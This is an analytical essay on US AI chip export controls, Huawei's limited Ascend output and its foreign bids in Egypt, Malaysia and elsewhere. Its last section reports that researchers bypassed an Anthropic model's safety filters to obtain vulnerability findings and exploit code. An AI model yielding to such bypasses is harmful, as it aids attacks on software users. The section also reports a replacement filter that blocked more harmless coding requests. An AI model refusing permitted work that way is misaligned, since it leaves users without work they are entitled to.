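Chinese suppliers may also have replaced the computing power that Nvidia's lost chips would have provided, because the best chip Nvidia could legally sell in China in early 2025 was the H20. If the lost chips were H20s, they had the processing power of about 90,000 H100s, while Huawei's extra 270,000 chips had that of about 160,000. This comparison somewhat overstates Huawei's advantage, since it leaves out the H20's fast memory, which matters for inference. Still, it suggests that Chinese suppliers can now fill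 the gap left by the chip that Washington used to allow. The H200 and the Blackwell chips are several times more powerful and would be harder to replace.

The growth was mostly in chips suited to inference, or running finished models. Shipments of graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies most often use for training, fell by 26 per cent. Shipments of other AI chips, including those designed for narrower jobs such as inference, rose by nearly 80 per cent and overtook those of GPUs. Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon supplied 95 per cent of these other chips, to government agencies, telecoms companies and internet firms. As the theory predicts, the buyers who need the least from a chip switched first.

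### What Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, and Epoch expects it to make 5.9 million in 2026. The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch expects Huawei's 2026 output to equal 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's to equal 23 million. Huawei's total would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent within Epoch's margin of error.

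Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reached a similar answer in December 2025. Its main case assumed that Huawei would make 400,000 chips in 2025 and a million in 2026, and its deliberately aggressive case assumed twice as many. Epoch's later estimate matches the aggressive case for 2025 and is halfway between the two cases for 2026, so Huawei has produced more than McGuire thought likely. His conclusion still holds because even the aggressive case gave Huawei only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026.

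The relevant comparison for backfill is with what China would have bought from Nvidia, which is only part of Nvidia's worldwide output. In McGuire's scenario, Nvidia sells China three million H200s in 2026. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so Huawei's whole output that year would replace about 29 per cent of that processing power. China used to provide 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. If it bought 20 per cent of Nvidia's computing power today, Huawei would replace about 19 per cent of what it bought. Both figures overstate backfill by including chips that Huawei would have made without the controls, but they also leave out other Chinese chipmakers. The next four together ship about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei, though Alibaba's main chip, the Zhenwu 810E, is reportedly comparable only to the H20.

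#### Memory

The main limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it working. The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produced very little of it at the start of 2026. Epoch's estimate for 2026 assumes that Huawei gets memory from any source it can.

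| Ascend model | Estimated output, 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower, more plentiful memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips contain foreign HBM, and Epoch expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of that memory in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Half of the year's chips avoid this shortage by using slower memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads the user's input, which takes more calculation and less data movement than writing the answer.

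Chinese HBM production should rise quickly after 2026. But Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's output. By then, the weakness of each chip would limit Huawei more than the shortage of memory.

#### Processors

The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Huawei's processors, but it cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the Taiwanese process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch expects SMIC to remain about that far behind until at least 2030.

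Until recently, Huawei did not depend on SMIC alone for its AI chips. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each 910C uses two dies, so they would be enough for almost 1.5 million chips. Huawei's past output is therefore a poor guide to what China can manufacture on its own. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei cut the size of each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. A defect is less likely to ruin a small die, so SMIC can deliver more working ones, but each does less computing.

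#### Prices and customers

Scarcity has begun to raise chip prices. Huawei recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were in short supply, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. A supplier with spare capacity would have less reason to raise its price so sharply while trying to win customers from a rival.

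The price rise also makes the 950DT less competitive on memory speed, which limits many inference jobs. Epoch assumed a price of about $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, although the B300 does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar. If $20,000 was the price before the rise, the 950DT now costs $32,000 and offers about 60 per cent of the B300's memory speed per dollar, while the B300 does 5.4 times as many calculations per dollar.

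DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of Epoch's estimate for a year's production of the chip. This plan is the best evidence that a leading Chinese laboratory will rely on Huawei's chips at large scale. However, DeepSeek intends to use them to run its models, while it and other leading Chinese laboratories still train largely on Nvidia chips, some of which they smuggle in or rent abroad.

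DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60 per cent as well as Nvidia's H100, although McGuire notes that the two chips' specifications are much closer. Nvidia's software is also more mature, so its customers get more of the performance they pay for.

### Two roadmaps

McGuire compared the 2025 roadmaps in which Huawei and Nvidia published the expected performance of their future chips. Nvidia's best chip was then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and he calculated that it would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 were slightly less powerful than its existing 910C. McGuire suggested that SMIC might be struggling to make chips as powerful as those with Taiwanese dies.

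Huawei has since sped up its roadmap. In September 2025 it scheduled the Ascend 960 for the last quarter of 2027, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). A year later, Huawei announced in *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) that one version, the 960DT, would be available in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and a second version in the third quarter.

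The new schedule releases the chip earlier but doesn't make it more powerful, since Huawei described its performance as doubling "as planned". A system of 4,096 of these chips performs 8 quintillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about 2 quadrillion per chip. That is twice as many as the 950DT and roughly as many as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Compared with a Huawei product line that stops at the 950, the earlier release could at most halve the seventeenfold gap during 2027. Writing in 2026, Epoch AI still expected a gap of about 17.5 times.

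The 960DT would not add much to total output either while memory is the limit. Huawei's figures imply up to about 250 gigabytes of HBM per chip, against 144 for the 950DT. At 250 gigabytes, the memory for 100 of the older chips would equip about 58 of the new ones, which together would have only about 13 per cent more processing power than the 100 older chips.

Huawei has responded by selling systems that link hundreds or thousands of its Ascend chips to work as one computer. Epoch considers this the area where the company competes best. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, argues that such systems are narrowing the "effective gap". That may be true for customers who can get enough chips, but larger systems use up more of a limited supply.

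### The H20 and the H200

The US government allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 in China until April 2025, when it began to require a licence. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and purchase commitments it no longer needed. The government later granted some licences, but by November Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s under them, according to Game Industry Library (2025).

By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese officials were asking whether a company that complied with American controls was discriminating against Chinese customers. Huang still estimated that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia that year if the company could sell competitive products there. In November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and Chinese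 competition, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025).

On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. Each chip had to pass through the United States for inspection and a 25 per cent tariff. Some officials hoped that selling China an older chip while withholding newer ones would slow its drive for chip independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Chinese regulators called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they would need, and were considering limiting each company's imports based on how many domestic chips it bought.

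The January 2026 rule that put the policy into effect also limited shipments to China to half the number shipped to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Between December and May the Commerce Department approved licences for about 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the totals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military links.

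Those 879,000 chips would have had about as much processing power as all the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. China took only a small part of them. In August Nvidia told investors that Beijing had restricted the sales and that it had shipped a fraction of what its licences allowed. Nvidia wrote off another $0.4 billion and could not pass any of the tariff on to customers.

Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, which at $20,000 a chip would be at most about 120,000 chips. Meanwhile, about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had each received only about 10,000, according to a Reuters report carried in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

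On 17 November 2026, a day after Washington announced its rule on remote access, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed data-centre chips of this generation to China. She had replaced Huang, who resigned on 12 November in a scandal that brought more scrutiny to Nvidia's Chinese business. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent.

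The halt cost Nvidia little. Chinese sales under the licences were about 2 per cent of its October-quarter revenue, which International Business Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Exit Could Hand China's AI Chip Market to Huawei* gives as $115.8 billion. Nvidia's research spending rose 64 per cent in the year to July, when it sold China almost no data-centre chips. This is evidence against the claim that lost Chinese sales deprive American research of funding, at least for Nvidia and at least during a shortage.

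### Who kept Nvidia out

Blackwell and newer chips are absent from China's legal market because Washington never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell them. Washington also closed the market for the H20 in April 2025. But for most of 2026, Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales. UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* relays remarks by Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who said that China, preferring to develop its own industry, had largely refused the H200 before Nvidia stopped shipping it.

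In December 2025, McGuire thought Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to win access to better chips, since China was too short of computing power to turn any away. Washington then offered much better chips and Beijing turned most of them away too, which counts against his view. He could still be right if Beijing was holding out for Blackwell, or if officials underestimated the shortage.

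Chinese buyers seem to have wanted Nvidia's chips, since exporters do not usually seek licences for customers who have shown no interest, and smuggling continued throughout. Many of the customers who moved to Huawei in 2026 did so under pressure from their own government while American chips were on offer, so it is hard to sustain the simple argument that export controls left a gap for Huawei to fill. IDC's figure for Huawei's market share therefore reflects Chinese procurement policy as well as American export policy.

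That procurement policy is older than the chip controls. Beijing launched its largest semiconductor programme in 2014 and 2015, spent an estimated $150 billion of public money on it, and aimed for domestic producers to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by the end of 2025. Their share reached about 30 per cent, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. One reason for the shortfall was that Chinese companies avoided domestic chips when they could get better foreign ones.

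CSIS argues that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers the customers that years of subsidies had failed to deliver, because companies that feared losing their foreign suppliers now had a commercial reason to buy Chinese. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. Chinese suppliers' share of the chipmaking equipment market was 10 to 15 per cent before the controls, and it rose from 25 to 35 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said that the controls had forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

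The timing supports CSIS, but its evidence does not separate the effect of fear of Washington from the effect of orders by Beijing. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecoms companies to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and these companies are among the main buyers of the Chinese chips in IDC's figures. Officials would probably have found such orders harder to enforce if the controls had not limited how many Nvidia chips companies could buy. The controls also helped convince Beijing that depending on American chips was dangerous, and it seems to have still believed this when Washington offered the H200.

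The November 2026 rule pushes Chinese companies further toward domestic chips, but it also makes some of those chips harder to get. Some Chinese firms design their own AI chips and pay Samsung or TSMC to make them. Any such chip above a performance threshold now needs an American licence, and both manufacturers have reportedly halted some shipments to Chinese customers. Those customers can turn to SMIC, but it already lacks the capacity to meet Huawei's demand.

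## Huawei's bids to sell AI chips in other countries

Beijing pressed many Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so Huawei's sales at home are not evidence of what customers would choose freely. Foreign buyers are not under that pressure, so if American restrictions drive them to Chinese suppliers, the effect should appear in their tenders and contracts.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have given 18 close US partners, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, unrestricted access to Nvidia's best chips and limited other countries' access (Adeli 2026, *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*). Critics predicted in early 2025 that the countries facing limits would turn to Huawei. But no country reached its limit, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

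A few days later, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the full Chinese stack is here" and that the administration was dropping the rule "just in time", according to The Star's *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies* (2025). Within a day of Teo's statement, the Malaysian government distanced itself from it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025). The trade ministry then said it had not developed, endorsed or coordinated the project between Huawei and a company called Skyvast, according to Bernama's *Malaysian Govt Not Involved In Skyvast-Huawei AI Initiative*. Malaysian buyers could still get Nvidia chips without an American licence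 at the time, so the project is weak evidence for Sacks's point.

Huawei made other offers that year. According to Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets*, it found no interest in the United Arab Emirates, and the state of its talks in Thailand was unclear, but a source called its talks with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority "advanced". Huawei offered a couple of thousand processors, and only its second-best model, because it could not make enough of the better 910C. It had completed no foreign sales by August 2026, according to Stan's *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, and Washington is scrambling* (2026).

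### Egypt

Huawei's most detailed known offer, which Bloomberg revealed on 26 August 2026, is a bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government. Huawei proposed to finish the work in 12 months and supply 2,008 Ascend chips. Of these, 1,408 would be top-end chips from the new 950 series, for training models. The other 600, either the same chips or older 910Bs, would run finished models in two smaller clusters.

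The order is small. On the figures Epoch AI uses, Nvidia's B300 does about 6.8 times as many calculations as Huawei's 950DT, so 2,008 of the Huawei chips would match about 300 of Nvidia's. They would take up about 0.13 per cent of the chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei's production limits would therefore not stop it from filling this order, but they would matter if many governments placed similar orders.

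Huawei's bid for an AI data centre in Egypt includes software as well as chips. Its partner is iFlytek, a Chinese voice-recognition company that has been on the Entity List since 2019. According to Channel Insider's *Huawei Bids for Egypt AI Data Center as US Weighs Counteroffer* (2026), the software would recognise vehicles and people and be linked to the national population database, and some examples in the proposal carry the insignia of China's Ministry of Public Security. China led the market for such systems long before Washington restricted AI chips, and that lead may have helped Huawei's bid.

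The State Department responded by asking Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to form a rival consortium. This may be the first time the United States and China have competed directly for one government's AI data centre, according to *华为投标埃及算力中心项目 据报已引起华盛顿警觉*, a report in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. Xi Jinping visited Cairo in early September, and the two governments agreed to "expand cooperation" on AI but signed nothing concrete. The day after he left, Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, met an unnamed group of American data centre developers.

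On 9 September Hindi announced a $1 billion data centre using Nvidia technology, with a planned capacity of 200 megawatts. The first phase, a $200 million, 20-megawatt site, is due to be finished within three years, according to Khaleej Times' *Egypt to build its first large-scale AI data centre using Nvidia technology* (2026). It could run about 10,000 of Nvidia's current chips if it housed no others, assuming each chip needs about 2 kilowatts including cooling.

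#### Whether the Nvidia site decided the tender

The Nvidia project and Huawei's bid appear to be separate, although the timing makes the Nvidia announcement look like an American victory over Huawei. *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) presents it that way. The Nvidia site is a commercial venture of Vodafone's business arm, the Egyptian engineering group Elsewedy Electric and Cassava Technologies, an African data centre company, while Huawei was bidding to build data centres for the state. Cassava announced in March 2025, 17 months before news of the Huawei bid, that it would install Nvidia chips in Egypt (Nairametrics, 2025).

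Egypt had not named a winner of its tender by late August, and the September announcement did not name one either. The announcement also gave no chip count or location, according to tech.africa's *Egypt’s first AI data centre targets 20 MW and $1bn*. The venture may still reduce the government's need for Huawei, because it offers computing to government bodies, as described in Cassava Technologies' *Launch of Egypt’s First National AI Factory*. A ministry could rent Nvidia chips there for ordinary work, though the army and police may want their own machines.

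#### Why Egypt considered Huawei

Washington has required licences for AI chips sent to Egypt since 2023. In *America's sanctions are now China's Huawei sales pitch* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics argues that licensing delays and uncertain access under such rules lead governments to look for other suppliers, and that Washington must then spend money to win back customers its own policies pushed away. But he gives no example of an Egyptian buyer whom Washington refused or kept waiting, and he accepts that Huawei's bid alone is little evidence about export controls as a whole. Cassava made its plans for Egypt while the same licence requirement was in force.

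Money is at least as plausible a reason for Egypt to consider Huawei as the American licence requirement. theCUBE Research's *Sovereignty just acquired a pyramid-shaped target* argues that the requirement had not been a barrier because American companies sold so little in Egypt. Egypt owes more than $165 billion abroad and has doubled its currency swap line with China, so it can pay in Chinese currency more easily than in dollars. The Wall Street Journal counted more than $30 billion in credit lines from Chinese state banks to Huawei's customers. Neither side's price for the Egyptian project is public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the financing is worth.

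Huawei has worked in Egypt for 25 years and has run the country's first public cloud region since 2024. At a summit there in 2026, it published a reference design for AI data centres in North Africa, according to *Huawei Hosts AI Data Center Summit in Egypt*. Given that presence, Huawei would probably have bid even if Nvidia's chips had needed no licence.

### Malaysia

In September 2026, Malaysia's government was leaning towards Huawei's 910C chips for a state-controlled AI cloud that would hold classified and personal data, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. The government had set aside 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) for the cloud in its 2026 budget, but the sources did not know how many chips it would buy. Choosing Huawei would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to have officially picked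 Chinese AI chips over American ones. One person familiar with the government's discussions said it regarded the decision as purely commercial.

The United States did not require a licence to export Nvidia's chips to Malaysia that September, so the controls then in force cannot explain Malaysia's interest in Huawei. The Korean reporter Choi, in *말레이시아, 美 경고에도 화웨이 AI 칩 채택 검토*, attributes that interest to concerns about data control. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was uneasy about the Cloud Act, an American law that lets courts and investigators make American technology companies hand over data, even from servers abroad.

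The Cloud Act is a better reason to avoid American cloud companies than American chips, because it applies to companies that hold data, not to those that only made the processors. If Telekom Malaysia, the national telecoms company, ran Nvidia chips in Malaysia, no American cloud provider would have the data. The choice of operator may matter more than the choice of chips. The government had reportedly picked Telekom Malaysia, which already works closely with Huawei on cloud services.

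Fear of future American rules could also have influenced the decision, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Malaysia was outside the 18 favoured countries in the Diffusion Rule, and after seeing Washington draw up one limit, its government had reason to expect another. The theory in the second section predicts that governments will act on such expectations before anyone cuts them off. The expectation would have been correct, since Washington imposed its licence requirement on Malaysia ten weeks after the report about Huawei.

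Malaysia was still considering American companies. Its government signed a memorandum with IBM in July, two months before the Huawei report, to explore work on sovereign AI (IBM 2026). Choi reports that Malaysian security officials planned to visit Washington in late September, and that the government was considering a different form of tender that would let Nvidia and other American companies bid more directly. American officials had objected to Malaysia using Huawei equipment to process secrets that foreign governments share with it.

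On 18 November Anwar and Trump announced that their countries would cooperate on the same cloud, with $50 million of American support, about a tenth of the budget. American companies may take part, but Malaysia will decide on the design, procurement and operation, according to The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development*. The infrastructure and data will remain in Malaysia's "possession, custody and control", the three terms the Cloud Act uses to define which data a company must hand over. The announcement left the choice of chips open.

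Egypt and Malaysia each received an American offer soon after news that they might buy from Huawei. They may have considered Huawei partly to get better terms from Washington, as the UAE and Jordan may have done when they bought Chinese drones. Reports of talks with Huawei therefore probably overstate how many governments intend to switch.

### South Korea and Latin America

South Korea is the first foreign country where Huawei has reportedly begun commercial sales of its AI chips. It has supplied its 950PR and 950DT chips and a larger system, the Atlas 950, since November 2026 through local partners including the security company SK Shieldus, according to *Huawei начала продавать ИИ-ускорители в Южной Корее*, a Russian-language summary of a report by the Taiwanese publication DigiTimes. The report gives no customer names or volumes.

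In South Korea, Huawei is competing with Nvidia, not filling a gap left by American export controls. South Korea would have had unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips even under the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule does not add it to the countries that need licences. Huawei's 950PR may appeal to companies that run models but don't train them.

By June 2026, Huawei had only begun to study using its Ascend AI chips in Latin America. Mark Chen, who runs its cloud business there, said it might use them in its own cloud services but gave no date, because the 950 series was "still in the early stages" of deployment in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Huawei would keep the chips and rent out computing time, so customers would not have to buy or maintain hardware, and Huawei could start with a small number of chips.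 Brazil, the region's largest market, was not yet under the licence requirement when Chen spoke.

### The Gulf

In contrast to Malaysia, the largest buyers in the Gulf states stayed with Nvidia, even though they needed American licences for advanced chips in 2025. G42, the Emirati state-backed AI company, got rid of its Huawei equipment. Washington then allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, according to the regional business publication EnterpriseAM.

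In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into the same country group as close American allies. G42 and its computing subsidiary Core42 may now buy advanced chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, unless BIS decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must ask BIS for an opinion on their status. The rule does not define what becoming an American company involves. June Park, a political economist whom EnterpriseAM interviewed, thinks Abu Dhabi is more likely to try to keep its status than to restructure the two companies. Saudi Arabia holds a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user.

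Washington's power to withhold chips thus reduced Huawei's role in the Gulf. This could work because Huawei was a poor alternative for companies that wanted tens of thousands of powerful chips. Matching the processing power of 35,000 GB300s would take about 240,000 of Huawei's 950DTs, or three-quarters of the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei could not have supplied the equivalent of even one of the two approvals without neglecting its customers in China.

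Chinese companies still have business ties in the region. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, and Lee cites a database of dozens of agreements that Chinese technology companies have made in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018. Many are for surveillance and smart cities, and the largest with a publicly known value is a $206 million joint venture from 2022. If the UAE lost its special status in 2027, these companies could build on those relationships, but they would still need enough chips.

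### Restrictions and interest in Huawei

| Place | Huawei's offer | American rule at the time | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, May 2025 | 3,000 units, through Skyvast | No licence needed | Government disowned the project |
| UAE, 2025 | Small number of Ascend chips | Licence needed | No interest; G42 bought Nvidia chips |
| Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Small number of Ascend chips | Licence needed | Talks with a state agency; Humain got an Nvidia licence |
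| Latin America, June 2026 | Ascend chips in Huawei's own cloud | No licence needed in Brazil | Under study |
| Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008 Ascend chips | Licence needed | No winner announced |
| Malaysia, September 2026 | 910C chips, number unknown | No licence needed | Undecided; US offered $50 million |
| South Korea, November 2026 | 950PR, 950DT and Atlas 950 | No licence needed | On sale; volumes unknown |

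The buyers' wealth, their existing relationship with Huawei and what they wanted from Washington seem to have mattered more than whether they needed licences. Malaysia could buy without a licence and came closest to choosing Huawei, while the UAE needed licences and showed no interest. If controls were the main reason for buying from Huawei, interest should have been greatest where licences were required. Egypt fits the critics' prediction better than the others do, and there are too few cases to establish a rule.

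The quantities are also tiny compared with Nvidia's. The Egyptian bid and the 2025 Malaysian announcement total 5,008 units, less than 0.1 per cent of the chips Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026, before adjusting for quality. Cassava alone is installing 12,000 Nvidia processors at five sites in Africa, according to ITWeb. Malaysia's sovereign cloud budget equals about 1.6 per cent of the data centre and cloud investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026.

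Small orders can still matter to Huawei, which entered many telecoms markets with modest contracts and then expanded. Engineers learn from a working installation, and the next buyer can inspect it. Stout's argument depends on this later growth, so it could be right even if the first orders are trivial, but Huawei would need many more chips to export than it has now.

### American measures against backfill

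Washington has tried to make Huawei's chips legally risky to use. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" could violate American export controls, because Huawei had used American technology to design and produce them. BIS soon removed that phrase during a dispute with Beijing and described the notice as an alert to industry about the risks of Chinese AI chips, according to Fortune (2025). But in August 2026 American officials again warned of penalties for using Huawei's AI chips without permission, according to Choi's *中화웨이, 이집트에 최첨단 AI 칩 2천개 공급 제안*.

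The American warning against using Huawei's chips rests on General Prohibition 10 of the export regulations, which forbids people to buy, use, finance or service an item that they know was involved in a violation. If Huawei needed a licence to have a chip made and did not get one, a foreign customer who knows this could break American law by using the chip. The legal argument is probably strongest for the 910C, which Malaysia was considering, because of the dies that TSMC illicitly made for Huawei. The warning matters most to buyers that depend on American suppliers and banks. A government already under heavy American sanctions would have less to lose by ignoring it.

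This makes the lack of foreign sales harder to interpret. Some governments may have rejected Ascend chips because they preferred Nvidia's, and others because they feared penalties. Any government that did buy them would have a reason not to disclose it. Huawei's exports may therefore be larger than public contracts show, although a deployment large enough to rival Nvidia's would be difficult to hide.

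The United States has also tried to make buyers a better offer. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models and applications for foreign customers. The Commerce Department can select priority packages for government support, including loans and guarantees. This support could offset Huawei's advantage in financing, but theCUBE Research found in September 2026 that the programme had not yet produced a deal. In Egypt, the State Department began putting together an offer only after Huawei had submitted its own.

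Countries may need more electricity as well as chips and loans. A $1 billion Microsoft project in Kenya failed in May 2026 because there was too little electricity, according to theCUBE Research. Egypt had rolling blackouts in 2023 and 2024. A supplier that can help build the power supply as well as the computers may win such contracts regardless of export rules.

### The new licence requirement in five countries

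In September, Telekom Malaysia could have ordered Nvidia chips for Malaysia's sovereign cloud without US approval. It would now need a licence for those chips or for AMD's advanced chips, under a requirement that began on 19 November and also covers Brazil and three other countries. If a licence took many months or came with conditions that Malaysia disliked, the US rule would make Huawei's offer more attractive.

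The exemption for American companies makes it likely that the commercial market will keep using American chips. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand for data centres to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants*. In that case, local companies would lose business to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. An analyst at another bank, RHB, thinks cloud providers may use more than one chip supplier in future, but he did not say Huawei would be one of them.

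About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to industry estimates reported in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Operators who lose those customers are unlikely to win them back by installing Huawei's Ascend chips, because the customers came largely for Nvidia chips and can already use Huawei's in China. Huawei also has little reason to send scarce chips abroad to serve Chinese customers.

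Malaysia has so far cooperated with Washington, and has told data centres not to serve seven companies that the United States blacklisted on 24 November. It has a lot of American investment to protect. In the first nine months of 2026 it approved about 60 billion ringgit of investment from the United States, compared with about 38 billion from China, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimates that the new rule could cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points if it disrupted data centres for six months and delayed a quarter of construction, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

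Huawei may have an easier opening in Brazil. A Brazilian company that could not get a licence for Nvidia chips could rent Ascend chips from Huawei's cloud, if Huawei goes ahead with the plan that Chen described in June. It could also rent Nvidia chips from an American cloud company, which needs no licence to install them in Brazil. Backfill would be evident if a buyer in one of the five countries sought an American licence, failed to get it in time, and then ordered from Huawei. In early December it was too soon to expect such a case, because the licence requirement was barely two weeks old.

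## What users did when two American models were withdrawn

If export controls drive customers to Chinese suppliers, the effect should appear sooner in AI models than in chips, because a software company can switch models in an afternoon while a government takes months to order chips. In June 2026, a single US government order unintentionally tested this by taking two of the world's most capable models off the market for about 18 days while Chinese rivals stayed on sale.

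### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for general use and had filters to block dangerous requests. Mythos had fewer filters and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's filters and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

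On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before making either model available to any foreign national anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

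In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the licence requirement covered every country. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls this worldwide reach unprecedented and notes that BIS had long advised that remote use of software was not an export. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

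Anthropic's defence was in effect a claim of foreign availability. In its tests, it found that several less capable models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers reported. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so by its own account no foreign supplier had an equivalent of the whole product.

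On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The government allowed a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure to use the model, but Fable stayed offline. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" on the risks (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Meanwhile, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and customers could use Fable again the next day.

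Anthropic restored Fable with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more of users' harmless coding requests, which went to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Most subscribers could use only half their weekly allowance on Fable until 7 July, and had to pay extra after that.

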